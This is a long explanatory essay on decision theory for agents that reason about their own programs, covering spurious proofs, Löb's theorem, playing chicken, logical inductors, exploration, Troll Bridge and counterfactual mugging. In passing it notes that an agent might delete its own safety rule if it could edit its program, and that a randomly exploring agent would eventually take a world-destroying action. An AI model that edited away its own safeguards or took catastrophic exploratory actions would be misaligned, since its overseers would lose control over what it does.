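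If the agent had made an ordinary mistake, such as thinking the ten was forged, it could find out by watching another customer spend it. Watching doesn't help here, because the agent already knows that U returns 10 to anyone who takes the ten. More thinking doesn't help either, because it only produces more valid proofs. Demski and Garrabrant call a claim like the one about the ten a spurious counterfactual. The agent derives that an option would go badly, but the claim holds only because the agent doesn't take that option.

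### How long does the search have to be?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that arguments like this one confuse "P is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P". The difference matters because Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and a bounded agent might give up before finding it.

Critch closed this gap with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □[n]P for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as the length limit of a search. Suppose the system can prove, for all k,

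□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system can prove p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when we turn it into a proof that the first proof exists. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional in real theorem provers. In that case, f only has to outgrow every multiple of the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because one general argument covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. If the general argument takes 20,000 characters, applying it to a limit of a million adds about 20 binary digits, and a limit of a billion adds about 30. The agent's limit therefore grows much faster than the proof it has to find.

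For the two bills, let p(k) be the sentence P about an agent that checks every proof of up to k characters. Lines 1 to 4 above show that □[k] p(k) → p(k) for every k, so here f(k) is k, which grows fast enough. By Critch's theorem, P is true of every agent whose limit is above the threshold. P is true only if the agent takes the five, so all of these agents take it. An agent whose limit is too small to prove anything useful takes the ten by default, so it does better than the agents that search longer than the threshold.

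The same kind of loop can also be useful. Critch's main application is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. His program FairBot reads its opponent's program and searches, up to a length limit, for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots with large limits cooperate with each other. The bounded theorem applies because both would find any short enough proof that they both cooperate, and would then cooperate. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them either expected the programs to wait for each other until both searches ran out or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. A ban on self-fulfilling proofs would protect the agent with the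 two bills but would also prevent this cooperation.

Critch's limit is on the length of proofs, not the time spent searching for them. Even in an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 characters, so no physical machine could check them all. An agent that tries every string in turn may be safe only because it is too slow to reach a spurious proof. The forum contributor cousin_it (2012) asked in the comments on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* whether a program could build a spurious proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and another commenter sketched a way to do it. If that works, a better theorem prover would lose the protection that a slow one has.

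### Which proof comes first?

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent we have looked at is biased. It acts only on proofs that favour the five, so finding the correct values for both bills doesn't change what it does. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found about the two bills, whichever one it favoured. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the correct values follow from U in a few lines. Another forum post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, also predicts that a search will find the correct proof first in simple cases, but with less confidence for complicated universes.

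cousin_it explains why complexity matters. Suppose U carries out a long calculation before it pays out for the ten, although the payment is still $10. An honest proof of this payment has to follow the calculation to the end. A spurious proof can ignore the calculation, since it relies on the agent never taking the ten, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that looks at short proofs first may then find the spurious one. cousin_it adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might take the right bill because of a spurious proof.

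An agent can choose the worse act even if it checks that its proofs are valid. In cousin_it's main example, a separate program supplies the proofs, and the agent takes any act that a valid proof shows to be best. The supplier searches for a proof that the worse act is best and ignores all others. By Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and ends up with $5 instead of $10. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov compares the supplier's rejection of ordinary proofs to motivated scepticism.

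In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly how search order affects one class of agents. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells them whether a statement is provable. For each bill, the agent goes through a list of possible payments and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this bill, I get this payment". It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payment, and we can suppose it takes the ten if there is a tie. If it could prove that it won't take a bill, every such statement about that bill would be provable, so it would record the first payment on the list.

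Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payments and on the first payment in each list. For our two bills, his rule gives these results:

| First payment tried for the five | First payment tried for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | Five |
| $10 | $0 | Five |
| $0 | $0 | Ten |
| Any | $10 | Ten |

In the first row, if it were provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would record $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, and so would not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent doesn't take the ten. This argument works only because the agent's formal system can prove which payment the agent would record, which requires information about the order of the search.

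An agent that acts on the first proof it finds may act on a spurious one if its proof system can establish what the search would find, its limit on proof length is large enough, and no genuine proof turns up earlier. The genuine proof is likely to come too late when the real consequences of an action take a long time to calculate, as they often do for agents in a complicated world.

### Playing chicken

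Nesov proposed a repair for Slepnev's agent. Before the agent looks for the results of its acts, it tries to prove, for each act, that it won't perform that act. If it succeeds, it performs the act at once. This is called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

With this rule, the derivation for the two bills fails at line 1. Suppose P were provable. Then the agent could prove that taking the ten brings $0. It can also prove from the text of U that taking the ten brings $10. Together these imply that it doesn't take the ten. The rule would make the agent take the ten once it found a proof of that, so it would no longer be true that the agent takes the five if P is provable.

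More generally, if the system proves only truths, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten or that it won't take the five, because the agent would respond to either proof by taking that bill. The agent therefore can't prove two different payments for the same bill, and what it does prove about each bill is correct. It resembles the device that turns on whichever light nobody predicted, except that the agent never has to act against a proof about itself. An agent with a limited search can also use the rule for the two bills, but its check has to allow slightly longer proofs than the main search, because deriving "I don't take the ten" from a spurious proof takes a few more lines.

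Benson-Tilsen shows that his agents are guaranteed to choose the best act, whatever the true payments are, only if their lists start with the highest possible payment for every act. Such an agent would record the highest payment for any act it could prove it won't perform, which has the same effect as playing chicken. He still finds playing chicken unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do and might delete the rule if it could edit its own program. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities.

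Fallenstein noticed that the rule also gives the agent an odd idea of what taking the other bill would mean. A statement is provable in Peano arithmetic if it is true in every model, meaning every structure that satisfies the axioms. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". In some of these, an extra number counts as the code of a proof that nobody could ever write down.

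In the ordinary model, the agent takes the ten. It takes the five only in models that contain a "proof" that it won't, because the rule responds to such a proof by making it take the five. So when the agent works out what the five would bring, it is in effect working out what would happen if arithmetic proved that it wouldn't take the five and it then took it. This does no harm if the clerk pays what each bill is worth.

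But suppose the clerk pays $20 for the five, or nothing if there is a proof that the agent won't take it. There is no such proof, so it seems that the agent would get $20 by taking the five. However, such a "proof" exists in every model in which the agent takes the five. The agent therefore proves that the five would bring nothing, and takes the ten for $10. It finds exactly one payment for each bill, so its calculations show no sign of a mistake. An agent with stronger axioms can avoid this problem, but one can construct a similar problem for it. The example shows that playing chicken removes the spurious proofs without giving the intuitively right answer about the untaken act, even if the clerk is unfair to pay according to what is provable about the agent.

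A related example, from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that we can't identify genuine counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 always yields 5. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do. So the agent performs act 2. Yet a fairly short proof shows that if the agent performs act 1, it gets 0, because it would perform act 1 only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. Most of us would say instead that if the agent had performed act 1, Peano arithmetic would still have been consistent and the agent would have gotten 10.

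### Can we reason from a contradiction?

The agent needs a way to suppose that its program returns something it doesn't return, without that supposition implying every statement. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes two attempts to formalise such logical counterfactuals.

One attempt extends Pearl's causal graphs by giving the agent's algorithm its own node, with arrows to every place where the algorithm runs. To evaluate an option, we set this node to the option and work out the effects. If two copies of the agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, setting the node changes both of their actions.

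The difficulty is building the graph. A detailed description of the world describes molecules rather than algorithms, and nobody has a general way to recognise that two physical processes run the same algorithm, particularly if the programs are in different languages. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or base its choice on a rough model of the agent. The graph would have to show how setting the agent's output affects every algorithm related to it in ways like these.

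The other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks each available policy against each outcome. It returns the first policy for which Peano arithmetic proves that adopting it leads to that outcome. When the agent evaluates itself, this order has the effect of playing chicken. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the agent won't adopt a policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, so the agent would adopt that policy or another that it provably won't adopt.

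This procedure needs a halting oracle, and it finds a good policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome. There may be no such proof if the world involves chance. The procedure can also do badly against a weaker reasoner. Suppose a person and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the sum is at most 10, each receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows that the agent can predict them writes 9. The agent proves that the person will write 9, so it writes 1 and gets $1.

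The procedure also fails when we use it to work out what would be best for another program to return. Take a program that always returns "Low", in a world where the reward is 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Peano arithmetic proves that this program never returns "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "Medium", it would get 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "Medium", although "High" is better. Playing chicken doesn't prevent this, because the program doesn't respond to proofs about itself. One could answer that such a program has no more options than a rock with "Low" written on it, but then we need a criterion for when a program has options.

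### People take the ten

Demski and Garrabrant agree that people take the ten without difficulty, which might suggest that the problem comes from a strange way of building agents. Someone who is sure of taking the ten might still say something absurd if asked about the five, such as that they would have to be blind to take it. This does no harm, because they still conclude that taking the five is worse. A formal agent can be in the reverse position, where it takes the five, knows that it will, and draws absurd conclusions about the ten.

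They also say they don't expect intelligent machines to break down by working out their own actions in advance. They are interested in the gap in our account of choice, since people evidently do something that works and we can't yet say precisely what it is.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the example is a prediction, but it doesn't show that every agent needs a theory of logical counterfactuals. There are two easy ways to avoid the problem with the two bills. According to a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, leaving the agent's source code out of the axioms blocks the step that uses Löb's theorem. The agent then treats its own output as an unknown and can prove only the correct payments. Benson-Tilsen mentions that if the universe responds only to what the agent does, the agent could consider what other programs would earn in its place. A program that always takes the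 ten earns $10, and one that always takes the five earns $5, so neither supposition leads to a contradiction.

Both solutions again treat the agent as separate from its world, as Alexei is from his video game, and so lose the advantage that made deduction attractive. An agent that doesn't know its own program can't recognise it inside a predictor. An agent that imagines a different program in its own place, but leaves a copy of itself elsewhere unchanged, misses that the two would have acted alike. So the failure shows that a bounded agent needs some safeguard if it chooses by proving material conditionals about itself. The failure creates a need for logical counterfactuals only if the agent must also work out for itself which other parts of the world depend on its program.

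## Does uncertainty about one's own computation solve the problem?

An agent that acts on proofs about its own program can go wrong because it may settle its choice before it has properly compared its options. A bounded agent might seem safe from this. Its choice is the result of its computation, so it can't finish computing the choice before it chooses. Until then, it assigns nonzero probability to both taking the five and taking the ten, so it can ask what to expect given each act without supposing anything it knows to be false.

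To be uncertain about its own computation, an agent needs probabilities for claims that logic has already settled. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so it would make the agent certain of the 87,653rd digit of π without any calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way for an agent to assign sensible probabilities to such claims while it is still working them out.

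### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's beliefs as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents for a sentence φ on day n means that the agent thinks φ is 75% likely that day, which we write as P_n(φ) = 0.75. A slow theorem prover outputs proofs over time, and the agent has to set sensible prices before they arrive. By day n, for example, the prover might have output everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

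The traders in this market are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market charges 15 cents for each claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits that nobody can predict efficiently. A trader who sold one share for each digit would pay out $1 about one time in ten and earn 5 cents per share on average, so its total profit would grow without limit. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents. Similarly, if the agent always takes exactly one of the two bills, the prices of "it takes the five" and "it takes the ten" must approach a total of $1, because otherwise a trader could buy or sell both for a guaranteed profit.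 This happens even if nobody can yet calculate which bill the agent will take.

The market can also handle sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders bought heavily below 50 cents and sold heavily at 50 or above, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change gradually with the prices, so a trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises does neither at some price in between. An agent that acts on market prices needs this feature because some of the sentences being priced are about what it will do.

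They prove that a computable procedure for setting such prices exists, but they describe it as impractical, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also doesn't make decisions. To turn it into an agent, suppose the choice between the two bills comes up every day. Let A_n be the bill the agent takes on day n and U_n the payment it receives. The expected value of taking bill a is

E_n(U_n | A_n = a) = Σ_u u × P_n(U_n = u and A_n = a) / P_n(A_n = a)

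where the sum covers every possible payment u. The agent takes the bill with the higher expected value. This is evidential decision theory with market prices as the probabilities.

### A belief that no bet refutes

Suppose the ten really does pay $10 every day, but the clerk works out the payment by a calculation that is too long for the agent to finish before it chooses. The agent has to rely on experience, and so far it has always taken the five. Today's prices are:

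| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| It takes the five and gets $5 | $0.999 |
| It takes the ten and gets $0 | $0.001 |
| It takes the ten and gets $10 | $0 |

Given these prices, taking the five has an expected value of 5 × 0.999/0.999 = $5, and taking the ten has an expected value of (0 × 0.001 + 10 × 0)/0.001 = $0, so the agent takes the five.

A trader can bet against the agent's belief by buying shares in "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" for almost nothing. Each share would pay $1 if the agent took the ten. But the agent takes the five, so the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. The seller loses nothing and can sell more shares tomorrow at the same price. If the seller started with most of the money in the market, it can keep the agent's belief in place indefinitely.

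Another trader could profit by selling shares in "the agent takes the ten" at a tenth of a cent each. That would only push the probability of taking the ten closer to zero, and would not change how much the agent expects to get if it takes the ten.

The market's guarantee covers prices, and the price of "it takes the ten and gets $10" is wrong by only a tenth of a cent. But to get the expected value of taking the ten, we divide by 0.001, the probability that the agent takes it, and the error becomes ten dollars. As the agent grows surer that it won't take the ten, every price can become more accurate while the expected value of the ten stays at zero.

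The agent does better if it can prove in time that the ten pays $10. If it assigns probability 1 to everything it has proved, and its probabilities obey the ordinary rules for "and" and "not", then it gives probability zero to "it takes the ten and gets $0". The ten then has the right expected value as long as the agent gives taking it any positive probability. The outcome is less clear with an ordinary logical inductor. *passing troll bridge*, a forum post, notes that a timely proof lets a small trader bet huge amounts without risk, so it can overwhelm the rich trader that maintains the false belief. This breaks an earlier argument that some logical inductors would settle on the five. According to the post, though, the right order of proofs could probably still make any logical inductor settle on either bill.

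### A cosmic ray

Even an agent that knows its own program perfectly can't be sure that its circuits will run it correctly, and some people expect this uncertainty to help. Demski and Garrabrant disagree, using the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent can therefore calculate what to expect if it goes right, but the answer is terrible. They think something has gone wrong if the agent always goes left for this reason.

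We can put numbers on the case. Say the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent and −100 to a damaged one. If only cosmic rays ever make the agent go right, the expected value given that it goes right is −100, whether they strike once in a thousand choices or once in a billion. Now suppose that the agent goes right with probability h while healthy and with probability r because of a cosmic ray. The expected value becomes

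(10h − 100r) / (h + r)

This is more than 5 only if h is more than 21 times r. So the agent will prefer the better path only if it already takes that path, while healthy, more than 21 times as often as cosmic rays force it to. Uncertainty about its act doesn't ensure this, because the result depends on why the agent might act otherwise.

### Exploring at random

One way to supply better reasons is exploration, taking an action that does not look best in order to observe its result. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each available act with at least a small probability ε. If ε is 1% in the example with the daily bills, the agent takes the ten about ten times in the first thousand days. Each time, the trader that sold shares in "it takes the ten and gets $10" pays out. As the trader loses money, the price of these shares rises, and the expected value of the ten approaches $10. From then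 on, the agent takes the five only when it explores.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If it explored on every hundredth day, it could believe that the ten pays $10 on days divisible by 100 and nothing on other days, and all its observations would fit that belief. On an ordinary day it would know that it wasn't going to explore, so the probability of taking the ten could fall back to zero. They suggest making the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do. With ε at 1%, for example, it would take the ten whenever its probability of doing so fell below 0.01. This extends playing chicken, where an agent performs any act it has proved it won't perform, to agents that reason with probabilities.

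Exploration can do great harm. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that if one available act would destroy the world, an exploring agent would eventually perform it. An agent with a 1% chance of performing it at each decision would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100 decisions. He would rather the agent explored only when it expected to gain more from the information than it lost by exploring. Such an agent would avoid that act if it suspected the result. But an agent that is already confident that the ten pays nothing may see no reason to try it.

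Another forum post, *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, calls exploration "a hack" and says the right decision theory should work with whatever uncertainty the agent naturally has. This requirement is hard to meet for the agent on the left path, whose natural uncertainty is all about cosmic rays.

### The security guard

Even safe exploration can lead the agent to the wrong conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. The agent therefore learns that stealing is profitable. But if it started stealing regularly, the interviewer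 would see this in its program and not hire it.

We can reproduce the problem with the two bills. On top of the bill it takes, the agent now receives $100 times the probability that the market gave, just before the choice, to its taking the five. The agent explores 1% of the time, and the market can't foresee when. Its payments are:

| | It usually takes the five | It usually takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
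| Takes the five today | $104 | $6 |
| Takes the ten today | $109 | $11 |

Whatever the agent's habit, it finds that taking the ten pays $5 more than taking the five on the same day's terms. So it learns to take the ten and usually gets $11. If it habitually took the five, it would usually get $104.

This is Newcomb's problem again, with the market as the predictor. Like the coin flip that decides who takes the supplement, random exploration breaks the connection between an act and its usual causes. An agent that chooses by conditional probability therefore comes to choose as though it were calculating interventions. People who would take both boxes will think the agent has learned to choose correctly, while people who would take one will think exploration has hidden the connection that conditional probability was supposed to capture.

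The result depends on how good the predictor is. If it could also predict when the agent would explore, taking the five would earn $105 and taking the ten would earn $10, so the agent would learn to take the five.

### Troll Bridge

In the bills and job interview examples, experience may leave a belief uncorrected or shift it in the wrong direction. An agent can also lose a sensible belief because it finds a proof. Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

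In the version for agents that act on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each act would bring and takes the act with the highest proven value. Demski chose this kind of agent because it handles the two bills correctly. On the bridge, however, it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
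2. From its program, the agent crosses only if it has also proved a better result for crossing.
3. Crossing would then provably bring two different amounts, so it would be provable that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and this is provable too, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing brings −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10.
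6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing brings −10.

The agent can easily prove that wading brings 0, so it wades. Demski doesn't fault this choice. The agent can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and an agent that acts only on proofs has good reason to stay off. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, because this treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

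### Crossing as a calculated risk

An agent with probabilities ought to do better, because it can accept a small risk. If the troll would blow up the bridge with probability q, crossing is worth

10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

At q = 0.01 this is 9.8, and crossing is better than wading as long as q is below one half.

In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything that logic refutes. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, and if its probability of wading is zero, it wades. Otherwise it compares expected values and wades if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero.

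Suppose again that it is provable that crossing brings −10. Then unless crossing has probability zero, its expected value is −10, which is worse than wading. The agent could cross only because of the rule about zero probabilities, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10, and Löb's theorem again makes it provable that crossing brings −10. The agent is now certain that crossing brings the worst result, whatever probability it had given to its own logic being unsound.

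Changing the payoffs makes almost no difference. Demski notes that the agent would refuse to cross even if it lost only 0.000001 in an explosion. By the calculation above, it should then cross unless it thinks an explosion is more than 99.99999% likely. Having the agent cross when the values are equal doesn't help either, because one can design a troll that punishes that too.

This version assumes logical omniscience, but Demski says the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. An agent that uses a logical inductor and explores may cross the bridge for a long time and collect 10 on nearly every crossing. When it finds the proof, it stops crossing despite this record.

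A reader of the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own system is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Demski agrees that the case is not obvious for an agent that acts on proofs, but he says this defense doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which doesn't need to prove anything before it crosses. He compares the agent to a chess player evaluating a move, who has to work out where the move leads before judging that only a fool would make it. Otherwise, a good move could look foolish just because the player never makes it.

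The agent on the left path makes a similar mistake when it counts an act as bad because performing it would be a sign of damage. As with Fernandes's fly-swatter, the inference is sound for an observer. Someone who knew the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge would have reason to expect an explosion. But the agent is mistaken to use this inference to choose what to do.

Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents that reason logically need a rule like playing chicken to avoid being misled by spurious proofs about the two bills. But the rule can also make them cross the bridge for a reason that a troll can punish, and that possibility is enough to start the argument against crossing.

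### Should a proof always change the agent's mind?

One possible solution is to weaken the connection between proofs and beliefs. *passing troll bridge* uses a version of the Troll Bridge problem in which crossing safely is worth 1, wading 0.5 and an explosion 0. The troll punishes only exploration. If probabilities jump to 100% once a proof appears, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross. An ordinary logical inductor may end up refusing too, because a trader can bet without limit on a sentence that is already proved.

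The post therefore limits how many shares any trader can move at once. A trader with enough money at the start can then keep the expected value of crossing just above 0.5, even if a proof to the contrary turns up. This breaks the step from "the agent has a proof that crossing is bad" to "the agent won't cross", so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. The result depends on some assumptions and on one claim that the post doesn't prove. The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. The post claims that the market still keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved.

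In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds this kind of solution interesting but unprincipled. Respecting logic more closely normally improves an agent's beliefs, since it stops others from making a guaranteed profit at the agent's expense. But an agent that crosses the bridge only because it is slightly careless about proofs would stop crossing if someone made it more careful. Demski wants an agent that crosses while fully accepting every proof it finds.

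### Bets that the market refunds

His own proposal concerns how the agent gets its conditional probabilities. If the agent uses the usual ratio, a proof that crossing brings −10 immediately changes the expected value of crossing. Suppose the price of "it crosses" is 0.40, made up of 0.39 for "it crosses and gets 10" and 0.01 for "it crosses and gets −10". The expected value of crossing is (3.9 − 0.1)/0.40 = 9.5. After the proof, the price of "it crosses and gets 10" falls to 0 and the price of "it crosses and gets −10" rises to the full 0.40, so the expected value is −10.

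Hájek and other philosophers have argued that conditional probability is basic, and that the ratio P(A and B)/P(A) merely agrees with it where the ratio exists. They usually want to make sense of conditions with probability zero. Demski goes further and suggests that even when the ratio exists, a proof of "if A then B" need not raise the probability of B given A to 1. The agent would trade a separate contract for each conditional claim. A contract on B given A pays out if both are true and refunds the buyer if A is false.

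The price of the contract on crossing safely depends on what happens when the agent crosses. If the bridge has always held, the price stays high, and the agent may cross because crossing looks good. The agent can then no longer prove that, if there were a proof against crossing, it would cross only for a bad reason. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore fails, and the agent never finds a proof that crossing brings −10. Without that proof, the ratio and the contract price can agree in the actual case, and would differ only in the hypothetical case where the proof existed.

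A troll could instead punish anyone who crosses when the two differ. Demski answers that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by the ratio. Agents that decide by the ratio don't cross anyway, so nobody could get across, and he doesn't find it puzzling that an agent fails an impossible task.

If proofs don't settle these probabilities, something else has to constrain them, and Demski relies mainly on observed outcomes. When the agent performs an act, the contracts on that act pay according to what happened. He also wants contract prices to approach the ordinary ratios over time wherever the agent gets good feedback. He would like the probabilities of an act's possible outcomes to add up to 1, but warns that too many logical rules of this kind would bring back the original difficulty.

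The refund itself has a large effect on what the agent learns, as a small version of Newcomb's problem shows. The predictor is perfect, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The market thinks the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and that its choice has no bearing on what is inside. It therefore prices the payoff from one box at $5 and the payoff from both at $6. A trader that expects the contents to match the choice values them at $10 and $1, so it buys the contract on one box and sells the contract on both. Its profits are:

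| The agent's choice | Contract on the chosen option | Contract on the other option, if it stays in force | Total without refund | Total with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box (gets $10) | +$5 | −$5 | $0 | +$5 |
| Both boxes (gets $1) | +$5 | −$5 | $0 | +$5 |

In the first row, the opaque box was full, so the market settles contracts as if taking both would have paid $11, and the trader loses $5 on the contract it sold for $6. In the second row, the opaque box was empty, so the market settles as if taking one would have paid nothing. Nobody can ever show that these hypothetical payoffs are wrong. With refunds, the trader keeps its $5 each time, and prices should move towards $10 and $1. Someone who would take both boxes will think the refund throws away correct information about the other option. Demski lists this analysis as something still to check.

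Demski says that he has not built a working version of the proposal, and that he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly work out how to add contracts of this kind to a logical inductor. An agent that learns from results might also learn rules that work much like logic, in which case a troll could exploit inconsistencies in those rules.

The refund also brings back the problem from the daily bills. If the agent never takes the ten, the market refunds every contract on taking it, so the price of "$10, given that it takes the ten" can stay at zero forever. Demski accepts that an agent with these contracts would most likely still have to play chicken. The contracts keep the agent from trusting a proof over its experience, but it must still sometimes take an action to get experience of it.

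## When must an agent consider a different policy and not only a different action?

So far, an agent choosing between two bills has only had to ask what would follow from taking each one. In some problems, an agent also has to ask what it would do in a situation it isn't in. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game in which a player who thinks only about the card in her hand does badly on average.

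### A game with one card

Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants p to be as small as possible. Bob loses p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If he thinks the card is High with probability q, his expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

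This is smallest when p = q, so he does best by stating what he really believes.

They play only once. Bob sits in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks, so let us assume that he knows her policy. She has four to choose from:

| Policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
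| Show only a Low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a High card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice shows only Low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is High, and the reverse holds if she shows only High cards. He learns nothing only if she never shows a card. He then states a probability of one half, and she loses 25 cents whether her card is High or Low.

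Suppose Alice picks up a Low card. Showing it costs her nothing, which is the best possible result, so any reason to hide it must come from the deals where she gets a High card. If her policy is to hide Low cards, she can also hide High cards without giving them away, which reduces her loss with a High card from $1 to 25 cents. This policy costs her 25 cents in half of all deals and saves her 75 cents in the other half.

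The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory makes no difference here. Under either theory, once Alice has seen the Low card, showing it loses nothing and hiding it can't lose less. She also can't find the best policy by changing one response at a time. If she starts from always showing her card, she still expects to lose 50 cents whether she switches to hiding only Low cards or only High cards. She expects to lose less only if she switches to hiding both.

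According to Demski and Garrabrant, the game is equivalent to Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. An agent that is asked for money gets nothing back for paying, but before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. In the card game, the Low card corresponds to the toss that leads the predictor to ask for money. The payment is 25 cents and the reward is 75 cents, so the policy of paying is worth (75 − 25)/2 = 25 cents per game.

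### What creates the need?

Write o for an observation, π for a policy and π(o) for the act that the policy assigns to o. The expected value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ_o P(o|π) × u(o, π)

where P(o|π) is the probability that the agent observes o, and u(o, π) is the result it can then expect. Suppose that its policy doesn't affect what it observes, and that the result depends only on what it observes and what it then does. The formula becomes

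V(π) = Σ_o P(o) × u(o, π(o))

Each term now contains a single act, so an agent that waits for its observation and then picks the best act for it will follow the best policy without considering policies. This is true of the agent with two bills and a lamp that shows red or green, because the clerk pays for the bill the agent takes and ignores which bill it would have taken under the other light.

In the card game, Alice's result with a High card depends on what she would do with a Low one, because that affects Bob's guess. The terms can also depend on each other through P(o|π), if somebody decides what the agent will see by predicting how it would respond. An agent therefore has to compare policies when something in the world responds to what it would do in situations it isn't in, and that response affects something it cares about. An agent that remembers its past doesn't have to compare policies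 just because an early act changes what it sees later, since it can plan backwards from its last choice.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent's policy affects what it observes. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent at least $50 million. But the agent is much less likely to face this choice if its policy is to refuse.

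A second blackmail case in the same paper shows that evidential agents can go wrong in a way that causal agents avoid. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts what the agent would do if asked for $100 million. The researcher asks for the money if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that receives this request reasons that if it refuses, there must be a scandal, so it pays. But we can also work out what each policy costs before the researcher has asked for anything:

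Pay if asked: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

Refuse if asked: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

The policy of paying has no effect on the chance of a scandal and only makes the request almost certain to arrive. An evidential agent that compared the two policies in advance would choose to refuse.

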